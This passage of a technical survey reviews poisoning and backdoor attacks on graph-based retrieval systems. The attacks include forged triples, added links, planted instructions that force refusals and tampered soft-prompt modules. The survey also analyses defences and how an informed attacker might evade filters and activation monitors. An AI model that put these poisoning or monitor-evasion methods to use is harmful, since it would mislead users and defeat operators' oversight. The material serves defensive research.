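Here $d(s,v)$ is the number of links between a seed $s$ and the node $v$, and $\lambda$ was 0.5 in the experiments, so each link halves the influence. A node one link away from the seeds of six questions scores $6 \times 0.5 = 3$, while an entity that is the seed of one question and far from all the others scores 1. So the best target may be an entity that none of the questions mentions.

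The best version of the attack succeeded on 88% to 94% of questions across GraphRAG and HippoRAG 2, which ranks entities by spreading scores through the graph. In one test on GraphRAG, adding links succeeded 91.69% of the time, while rewriting summaries succeeded only 48.52% of the time. On HippoRAG 2, adding links worked best on one set of questions and changing scores worked best on the other. Checking the stored text would not detect added links or changed scores.

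The extra access brought little benefit over GRAGPoison, which scored between 86% and 89% in the same tests and slightly beat the new attack in one of them. The reported figures also have problems. Park and colleagues state that each altered item affected 4.57 questions in a test with 300 alterations, which implies 1,371 affected questions, but they sampled only 1,000. On HippoRAG 2, two of the success rates, 94.44% and 88.89%, match 17 and 16 out of 18. Park and colleagues counted only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack, so the actual sample may have been very small.

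### False triples and a soft-prompt system

All the graph systems so far in this section give the model text. Of the six studies behind the graph-retrieval results here, only *RAG Safety* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attacked a system that uses a soft prompt, G-Retriever. It also tested three text-only systems, and it used an existing knowledge graph instead of one built from documents.

The attacker can read the graph and add triples to it but cannot delete any or create new entities. Unlike attacks on knowledge graph embeddings, this one works without retraining. GPT-4 first suggests five believable wrong answers that are already entities in the graph. A language model trained on the graph then proposes paths of relations that could lead to an answer. The attacker follows each path along genuine links and forges only the last link, which leads to a wrong answer. For a question about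 Cornell's newspapers, the forged triple could be (Cornell University, has newspaper, The Harvard Crimson). If the genuine links don't reach far enough, the attacker also forges the earlier links.

The attack adds at most 20 triples per question to graphs that average more than 4,000. The table shows the results on WebQSP. The last column gives the share of questions whose top answer was one of the attacker's.

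| System | F1, clean graph | F1, random triples | F1, chosen triples | Attacker's answer on top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on Graphs | 70.3% | 67.4% | 38.1% | 42.8% |
| SubgraphRAG | 66.9% | 66.1% | 50.2% | 18.9% |
| GCR | 71.1% | 70.1% | 63.9% | 14.4% |
| G-Retriever | 52.4% | 52.2% | 46.3% | 15.0% |

Random triples did almost no harm, so the damage depended on which triples the attacker chose. Reasoning on Graphs was by far the most vulnerable system, but the attacker used that system's own published model to propose the paths, which made it easy to plant triples where the system would search. The other systems might have done worse under an attack designed around their search methods.

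F1 can also fall when the system still gives a correct answer. After the attack, Reasoning on Graphs included at least one correct answer for 75.6% of questions, down from 85.9%. Many WebQSP questions have several answers, and the system often added false ones to the true ones. The attack still worked when a different model wrote the final answer. F1 fell from 61.3% to 37.3% with GPT-4 and from 57.7% to 33.0% with DeepSeek-V3. Both models are old now, but both accepted false facts that a retriever had placed beside genuine ones.

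G-Retriever lost only about six points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that turning the subgraph into an embedding makes the attack harder to control than presenting false facts as ordinary text. But G-Retriever also receives the subgraph as text, and they did not test the embedding and the text separately. Its search may also have left out many of the planted triples. At least one planted triple reached the model for more than 90% of questions in Reasoning on Graphs and SubgraphRAG, but they give no such figure for G-Retriever.

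Di Francesco and colleagues found that G-Retriever's soft prompts hardly vary between graphs, which also makes the embedding explanation less likely. The small loss could instead be due to what G-Retriever retrieved, or to its training.

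## What text filters miss and what else has been tried

A filter that reads only text cannot detect an attack that leaves no suspicious text, such as a deleted link, an overwritten vector or a projector with altered weights. Experiments are needed to find out whether such filters also miss poisoned node text, and the answer may depend on what the filter looks for. Lyu and colleagues ran the only direct test on soft-prompt systems, and they used only one kind of filter.

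Research on RAG security has given less attention to defences than to attacks. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) puts data poisoning attacks at 28.4% of the literature and general defence frameworks at 14.9%.

### Perplexity filtering

A perplexity filter removes text to which a language model assigns low probability. Lyu and colleagues removed every node attribute whose perplexity exceeded a fixed threshold and ran BadSKP again. The table gives the results of the refusal attack in the frozen setting for three of the four trigger entities. Accuracy is measured on questions that don't involve the trigger.

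| System and trigger entity | Refusals, no filter | Refusals, filter | Accuracy, no filter | Accuracy, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Retriever, Switzerland | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| G-Retriever, Chicago | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| G-Retriever, Cornell University | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| GNP, Switzerland | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| GNP, Chicago | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
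| GNP, Cornell University | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.21 |

BadSKP still forced refusals on at least 70% of the questions in each of these tests. The filter did far more damage to ordinary answers than to the attack, which affects only questions about one entity. In the Switzerland test, G-Retriever's accuracy was 0.68 with no attack and no filter, and between 0.37 and 0.42 with the filter, depending on the attack.

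The filtered results for misleading answers are hard to interpret. BadSKP scored 0.73 on GNP with Joe Biden as the trigger, but the system was also getting 79% of unrelated questions wrong.

#### Why fluent text passes

Lyu and colleagues suggest that the filter failed because BadSKP's search keeps the added text fluent. They also suggest that accuracy fell because the filter flagged genuine attributes as attacks, since many are short or structured rather than full sentences.

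The two effects combine in this invented example. Suppose a genuine label has two tokens with probabilities of 1/10,000 and 1/100, because a name is hard to predict with nothing before it. The label's probability is $10^{-6}$, and its perplexity is $(10^{-6})^{-1/2} = 1{,}000$. If an attacker appends 30 tokens of ordinary prose, each with a probability of 1/10, the perplexity of the whole text falls to $(10^{-36})^{-1/32}$, or about 13. A filter with a threshold of 100 would delete the clean label and keep the poisoned one.

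If the filter drops clean nodes along with their text, it also strengthens the attack. In the earlier example of 20 clean nodes and 15 poisoned ones, removing ten clean nodes would raise the poisoned nodes' share of the average from 43% to 60%.

The explanation about short labels fits the trojaned setting less well. The same defence hardly affected accuracy there, which fell from 0.64 to 0.59 in the Switzerland test and rose from 0.51 to 0.55 in the Cornell test. The graphs presumably contained just as many short labels. The tampered module may have learned to work without them if the researchers fine-tuned it on filtered graphs, or the researchers may have used a different threshold. They don't report how many clean and poisoned attributes the filter removed, which would have settled the question.

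### Filters that read for meaning

BadSKP's poisoned nodes also contained a plain-language instruction, which doesn't belong in a description of a university. A classifier trained to recognise instructions might catch it, and so might a crude rule that flags any description addressed to the reader. Lyu and colleagues tested no filter of this kind, so they have shown only that BadSKP gets past a perplexity filter, not that it gets past text filters in general.

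An attacker could respond by leaving out the plain sentence and relying on the tuned wording alone. No one has tested that version either. The attack could be much weaker without the sentence, because it is unclear how much of BadSKP's effect comes through the textual channel.

False claims are harder to recognise than instructions. In *Cordon-MAS*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied documents planted to support false claims in ordinary RAG. Telling the answering model to look for contradictions between documents and ignore anything suspicious reduced the attack success rate (ASR) only from 34% to 24%. The model sometimes endorsed a planted claim even after noting the contradiction while reasoning. Asking it to classify the documents as dangerous or safe before answering lowered the ASR to 10% but doubled the number of model calls.

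#### Rewriting the text

Another common defence paraphrases retrieved text before the model receives it, to try to disrupt wording that an attacker has tuned. This suits graph data badly because paraphrasing can replace the names of entities. If "The Cornell Daily Sun" becomes "Cornell's daily newspaper", the system can no longer give the name the user asked for. Rewriting a description also changes the vector that the text encoder computes from it, which can change both retrieval and the soft prompt. Lyu and colleagues raise these objections but don't test paraphrasing.

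An operator could paraphrase only the descriptions and leave names and relations unchanged. This might disturb BadSKP's match between wording and vector, but a good paraphrase keeps the meaning, including that of the planted instruction, and so probably keeps much of the encoding. In the document tests of Yu and colleagues, paraphrasing did not lower the average ASR, which was 28.2% with it and 27.5% without. The attack in those tests, Confundo, optimises its documents to survive paraphrasing, so paraphrasing may work better against an attacker who does not do this.

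### Monitoring the model's internal state

Running a soft-prompt system requires access to the language model's internal vectors. A monitor that reads those vectors could in principle detect an attack through either channel, whatever the attacker changed.

#### The anchoring-strength monitor

Lyu and colleagues propose a monitor based on semantic anchoring. It takes the state $\mathbf{h}$ from which the model generates its next token and finds the token of the question whose vector is most similar:

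$$s(\mathbf{h}) = \max_{\mathbf{u} \in \mathcal{Q}} \cos(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{u})$$

The operator sets a threshold from clean examples, and the monitor flags any question that scores below it. This should require little extra computation, since the model computes these vectors anyway. Lyu and colleagues report that the monitor detects poisoned inputs and lowers BadSKP's ASR while preserving most ordinary performance, but they give no detection rate, false-alarm rate or ASR to support this.

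The score measures only similarity to the question, whereas the anchoring margin also subtracts similarity to the planted instruction. Because the monitor takes the maximum over the question's tokens, an attacker who knew about it would need to keep $\mathbf{h}$ close to just one of them. BadSKP already optimises $\mathbf{h}$, so adding a penalty for low scores looks straightforward. The penalty might make the attack less effective, but Lyu and colleagues don't report trying it.

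An operator may not need this kind of monitor to catch forced refusals, because a sudden run of refusals about Cornell would show up in a simple count of refusals by entity. Detecting misleading answers would be more valuable, because they look like normal output.

#### Learning what a poisoned answer looks like inside

Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *RevPRAG*, trained a detector on examples instead of choosing a score in advance. For each question, they recorded the activations (internal vectors) of the last input token at every layer of the language model. They labelled them as correct or poisoned, and trained a small network to place examples of the same kind close together. For an example $a$, another of the same kind $p$ and one of the opposite kind $n$, the training loss is

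$$L = \max\big(\mathrm{Dist}(a, p) - \mathrm{Dist}(a, n) + m,\ 0\big)$$

where $m$ is a fixed margin. With a margin of 1, distances of 1 and 3 give no loss, while distances of 1 and 1.5 give a loss of 0.5, so training pushes the unlike example further away. At test time, a new answer gets the label of the nearest of 100 stored examples.

On Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, the detector caught 98.2% to 99.4% of poisoned answers across five language models and wrongly flagged 0.6% to 1.9% of correct ones. Most alarms could still be false if attacks are rare. For example, if 100 out of 100,000 questions are poisoned, a detector that catches 98% of them with a false-alarm rate of 1% would raise 98 correct alarms and 999 false ones.

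The test may also have been easier than real use. The poisoned class contains only successful attacks and the clean class only correct answers, so the detector never has to tell an attack from an ordinary mistake. The researchers planted five texts per question in a system that retrieves five texts for each question. When all five planted texts reach the model, the detector might be responding to a context containing only similar planted passages.

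The attacker in RevPRAG's tests knows the retriever but not the language model, so it can't target the model's activations. BadSKP's attacker does know the model. RevPRAG reads activations from every layer, while BadSKP steers only those in the last, which may help the defender. But the detector would first need to learn from examples of soft-prompt attacks, since Tan and colleagues worked with document RAG.

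### Repairing the graph

GALGUARD, the defence by Olatunji and colleagues, tries to undo an attack before the graph reaches the model. GPT-4 Turbo first looks for anomalies in each node's text and writes a corrected version. The system then removes links between nodes whose vectors have low cosine similarity. The last part adapts GNNGuard, an existing defence that reduces the influence of suspicious neighbours while the GNN combines them. LLaGA has no GNN, so for that model GALGUARD applies the similarity check while building the node sequence and adds a trained vector that represents the whole graph.

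The order matters because similarity checks rely on clean text. If an attacker has already corrupted the text, genuine neighbours may look unrelated and false ones may look related. Olatunji and colleagues found that similarity-based defences fail in this situation.

Under the Metattack evasion attack, GALGUARD raised LLaGA's accuracy on Cora from 0.44 to at least 0.62, still well below its accuracy of 0.89 on the clean graph. On PubMed, it raised LLaGA's accuracy from 0.73 to at least 0.78, compared with 0.90 on the clean graph. Recovery was more complete after poisoning, which had reduced accuracy less. GraphPrompter's accuracy on PubMed rose from 0.85 to 0.89, close to its clean accuracy of 0.90.

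These results are only weak evidence of how well the text corrector works, because Metattack as used here changes links but not text. Metattack also selects its edits without accounting for the defence. An attacker who knew about GALGUARD could add only links between nodes with similar text.

BadSKP does something close to this by accident, because each planted node begins with a copy of Cornell's description and so would probably be among the most similar of Cornell's neighbours. A similarity check would keep the planted node and might remove a genuine link to a city or a person. Similarity-based pruning suits citation graphs better than knowledge graphs, where many useful facts connect dissimilar things.

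Correcting every node of a graph the size of Freebase would also be expensive, since it would take tens of millions of calls to a commercial model. Correcting only the 18 or so nodes retrieved for a question is affordable, but it delays each answer and happens after the altered text has influenced retrieval.

### Training on damaged graphs

A different approach leaves the graph unchanged and trains the language model to cope with errors in it. *DMI-RAG*, a 2026 poster by Fei, Fei and colleagues, treats two kinds of damage separately. Semantic damage gives a fact the wrong meaning, for instance by changing "founded" to "closed". Structural damage breaks or adds links, so that a chain of facts leads nowhere or to the wrong place.

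To counter semantic damage, the researchers train the model on pairs of answers to prefer the one from a clean graph over the one from a corrupted graph. To counter structural damage, they train it to give a subgraph and a harmlessly altered copy similar internal vectors, and to give a maliciously altered copy a different vector. A second model produces increasingly confusing corruptions as training goes on.

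The researchers corrupted 10%, 20% or 30% of the links, mixing false links, deletions and changed relations in equal parts. They then measured the share of correct answers lost:

$$\mathrm{RDR} = 1 - \frac{\text{exact matches on the damaged graph}}{\text{exact matches on the clean graph}}$$

With 30% damage on HotpotQA, DMI-RAG's exact-match score fell from 46.2% to 39.8%, a relative drop of 13.9%. The best alternative, an adversarially trained RAG system called ATM, fell from 43.1% to 30.2%, a relative drop of 29.9%. A model with ordinary fine-tuning lost 49%.

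Separating the two kinds of damage seems to account for only part of this gain, and much of it may come from training on difficult examples. Performance fell by 2.2 percentage points without the structural objective, 4.0 without the semantic one, and 8.3 without the gradually harder corruptions.

Training took three or four rounds of about 13 hours each on 16 A100 GPUs, and the finished system responded 38% more slowly. G-Retriever keeps its language model frozen, so an operator would have to either train that model, losing one of the design's main computational savings, or adapt the method to the GNN and projector.

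Fei and colleagues considered three scenarios in which attackers know about the defence. They report that detection stayed at 100% in the first, and that attacking both kinds of robustness at once made the corruptions easier to detect. But in their poster they don't explain what the system detects, or give a false-alarm rate or the accuracy of answers under these attacks. The scenarios deserve a fuller paper, but for now they are weak evidence. The poster also doesn't include a soft-prompt system.

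### Splitting the evidence into groups

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence called RobustRAG. It divides the retrieved passages into separate groups, has the language model answer from each group alone, and combines the answers in a way that limits any one group's effect. Its robustness guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence.

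In one version, the system extracts keywords from each answer and keeps those that appear in many answers. The model writes the final answer from these keywords without seeing the passages. In another version, the system combines the groups' predictions for each next token. If it averages ten predictions, a single bad group can lower the leading token's probability and raise a rival's by at most 0.1 each. A token that leads by more than 0.2 therefore stays in front, whatever the bad passage contains.

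On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. For 38% of the questions, its answer would provably stay correct under any attack within the limit, which was mainly one malicious passage in ten. RobustRAG cut the success rate of two known attacks from over 90% to about 10%.

The proof depends on the limit, and Xiang and colleagues state that useful passages must outnumber malicious ones. RobustRAG did less well in tests by others. Yu and colleagues measured an ASR of 14.3% with it and 27.5% without it. In the DMI-RAG experiments, its RDR was 30.7% on graphs with 30% damage.

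#### Does the guarantee survive pooling?

RobustRAG's guarantee is a counting argument. One bad passage can affect one answer because the other answers come from inputs that don't contain it. Suppose an operator splits G-Retriever's written-out graph into ten groups but places the usual soft prompt in front of each. The answer from group $j$ is then

$$r_j = \mathrm{LLM}\big([\tilde{e}_{\mathcal{G}_q};\ \text{text of group } j;\ q]\big)$$

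All ten contain the same $\tilde{e}_{\mathcal{G}_q}$, which is computed from the average of all the nodes in the subgraph. One altered node can therefore change all ten answers, so the guarantee no longer holds.

For the counting argument to work again, the operator would have to split the graph before the GNN runs and compute a separate soft prompt for each group. Splitting the node vectors afterwards would be too late, because four rounds of message passing may already have carried a planted node's content into its neighbours. The argument works with separate subgraphs because it makes no assumption about how the model turns a group into an answer.

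But graphs make it difficult to form useful groups. The model can't answer a question that needs two facts in sequence if those facts fall into different groups. Nearly every fact about Cornell also involves the node for Cornell, so each group would probably need a copy of it. If the attacker has edited Cornell's description, as in BadSKP, the edit enters every group. The operator could leave descriptions out and use only names and relations, though answers would be somewhat less accurate. For the defense to work, the 15 planted nodes would still have to end up in a minority of the groups, which is unlikely if the system distributes them evenly.

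Replacing the average with a median would limit how far a few extreme nodes could move the pooled vector. It wouldn't help once message passing had spread their content to other nodes, and it would give no proof about the language model's answer.

#### Keeping raw text away from the answering model

The defence in *Cordon-MAS* separates tasks instead of passages. One model reads the retrieved documents and reduces them to simple claims, each with an entity, a relation and an object. An auditor then gives each claim a risk score:

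$$R = I \, (1 - S)$$

Here $I$ measures how much the answer would change without the claim, and $S$ is the share of claims about the same entity from other documents that agree with it. A claim with $I = 0.9$ and $S = 0.1$ scores 0.81, above the threshold of 0.65, so the auditor rejects it. If two or three planted documents raise $S$ to 0.5, the score falls to 0.45 and the claim passes to the model that writes the answer, which receives only approved claims.

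This lowered the average ASR from 27.5% to 2.1% across five question sets. The system declined to answer 40% of clean questions, though it was right more often when it did answer. Overall, it answered about 49% of clean questions correctly, compared with about 53% for undefended RAG. Yu and colleagues also tested attacks that plant several documents supporting one another, and these attacks got past the auditor 70.3% of the time.

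A knowledge graph already stores facts as simple claims, so an operator could apply the same idea by withholding node descriptions from the model. That would remove BadSKP's instruction from the textual channel, but the soft prompt would still carry information from the descriptions unless the GNN also used only approved triples. Planted nodes that support each other would remain a problem.

### Recording who wrote what

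Provenance checks look at the source of content, whereas most of the defences above try to judge the content itself. A system that records who added each node could exclude BadSKP's 15 planted nodes without analysing their wording, provided the operator has some reason to distrust the account that added them. That condition is hard to meet when the graph is open to the public. An attacker could also edit the description of a trusted node, such as Cornell's, so the system would need to keep a history of edits as well.

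Checking the author of each retrieved fact is not enough when links decide which facts the system retrieves. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), who also wrote the DMI-RAG paper, demonstrated this in *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory*. They studied graphs that several people or programs write to, including ones built with HippoRAG 2. Their attacker adds links that move someone else's genuine passages up or down the ranking. Every passage the model receives is authentic, so checking its author reveals nothing wrong.

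HippoRAG 2 ranks passages with a random walk that starts from the question's seeds and follows links. A new link diverts part of the walk. If $\pi(s)$ is the share of the walk at seed $s$, $\mathrm{str}(s)$ is the total weight of its existing links and $W$ is the weight of each new link, the target gains roughly

$$\kappa = (1 - \alpha) \sum_s \pi(s)\, \frac{W}{W + \mathrm{str}(s)}$$

where $\alpha$ is the probability of restarting the walk, here 0.5. In one of the paper's examples, a question has four minor seeds with shares near 0.001 and link weights of 3, and one busy seed with a share of 0.012 and a link weight of 20. Five new links of weight 1 give a gain of about 0.00079. The wrong passage was 0.00076 short of the top five, so it gets in. Six such links changed the selection for up to half of the questions that HippoRAG 2 answered through its graph.

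#### A rule for links

Discarding selected passages close to an untrusted link made retrieval worse in a test on long conversations between two people. Under one attack, the correct passage stayed in the top five for 50% of questions with no defence, but for only 17% when the system discarded passages within two links of the attacker's additions. The attacker attaches links to the victim's own material, so this defence discards that material.

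Fei and colleagues instead propose counting a writer's link in someone else's search only if the link touches a record that the writer added. With this rule, the correct passage stayed in the top five for about 59% of questions under all six attacks. The rule didn't reduce recall on clean questions, whereas excluding everything the other person wrote reduced it by 17.9 percentage points.

This is one of the few defences here with a detailed test against an informed attacker. Such an attacker can still divert part of the random walk by adding records linked to the victim's seeds. But even an attacker who added up to 1,024 records per question and searched for the best places to attach them displaced the correct passage undetected on at most 9.5% of questions. The researchers also prove a bound on what one writer can change, but only for this kind of random walk. They leave GNN-based retrievers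 to future work, and one party with many accounts could get around a per-writer limit.

The rule wouldn't stop BadSKP, because each planted node is the attacker's own record and the rule would accept its link to Cornell. Node checks and link checks therefore cover different attacks, and an operator would need both. Neither helps once the GNN has pooled the nodes into a single vector, because that vector doesn't show which writer contributed what.

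#### Vectors and modules

Stored vectors are easier to verify. An operator who still has the text can encode it again with a trusted encoder and compare the result with the stored vector. Any real difference points to tampering or an outdated entry. The check doesn't reveal poisoned text, whose vector will match.

Searching for unusual vectors is less dependable. Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework*, planted rules whose vectors lay near the centre of the likely questions, and standard outlier detectors caught only some of them. Their own detector kept every poisoned rule from the model, but the database had just 60 genuine rules in three known categories, and the detector relies on the mixture of categories that their attack produces.

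Users can check whether anyone has altered a downloaded GNN, projector or text encoder since its release by comparing the file's cryptographic fingerprint with the publisher's. This would reveal STAG's wrapped encoder if the user checked it against the original, but it doesn't help when the publisher is the attacker, as in BadSKP's trojaned setting. Training the GNN and projector in-house avoids that problem and takes relatively little compute because the language model stays frozen.

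A simpler option is to replace the graph channel with one trained vector used for every question, as Di Francesco and colleagues did on WebQSP without losing accuracy. Attackers could then no longer influence the model through the GNN or projector, though the model would still read any text they planted. Nobody appears to have tested this against BadSKP, and it makes sense only for tasks where the graph vector adds as little as it did on WebQSP.

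### Which defences cover which changes

The table returns to the five places where an attacker can write.

| Place | Defences that could detect or limit the change | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Source documents | Author records, RobustRAG, Cordon-MAS | RobustRAG and Cordon-MAS lowered attack success in document RAG |
| Node text | Filters that read for meaning, GALGUARD's text corrector, monitors of internal states, edit histories | Perplexity filtering largely failed against BadSKP; the anchoring monitor has no published figures; RevPRAG worked on document RAG |
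| Links | GALGUARD's similarity checks, DMI-RAG's training, the rule on writers' own records | Partial recovery on citation graphs; smaller losses on damaged graphs; strong results for random-walk retrieval |
| Stored vectors | Encoding the text again and comparing, outlier detection | Outlier detection tested on a database of 60 rules |
| Supplied modules | File fingerprints, in-house training, fine-tuning on clean data | Fine-tuning removed some backdoors only in part; no fair test for BadSKP |
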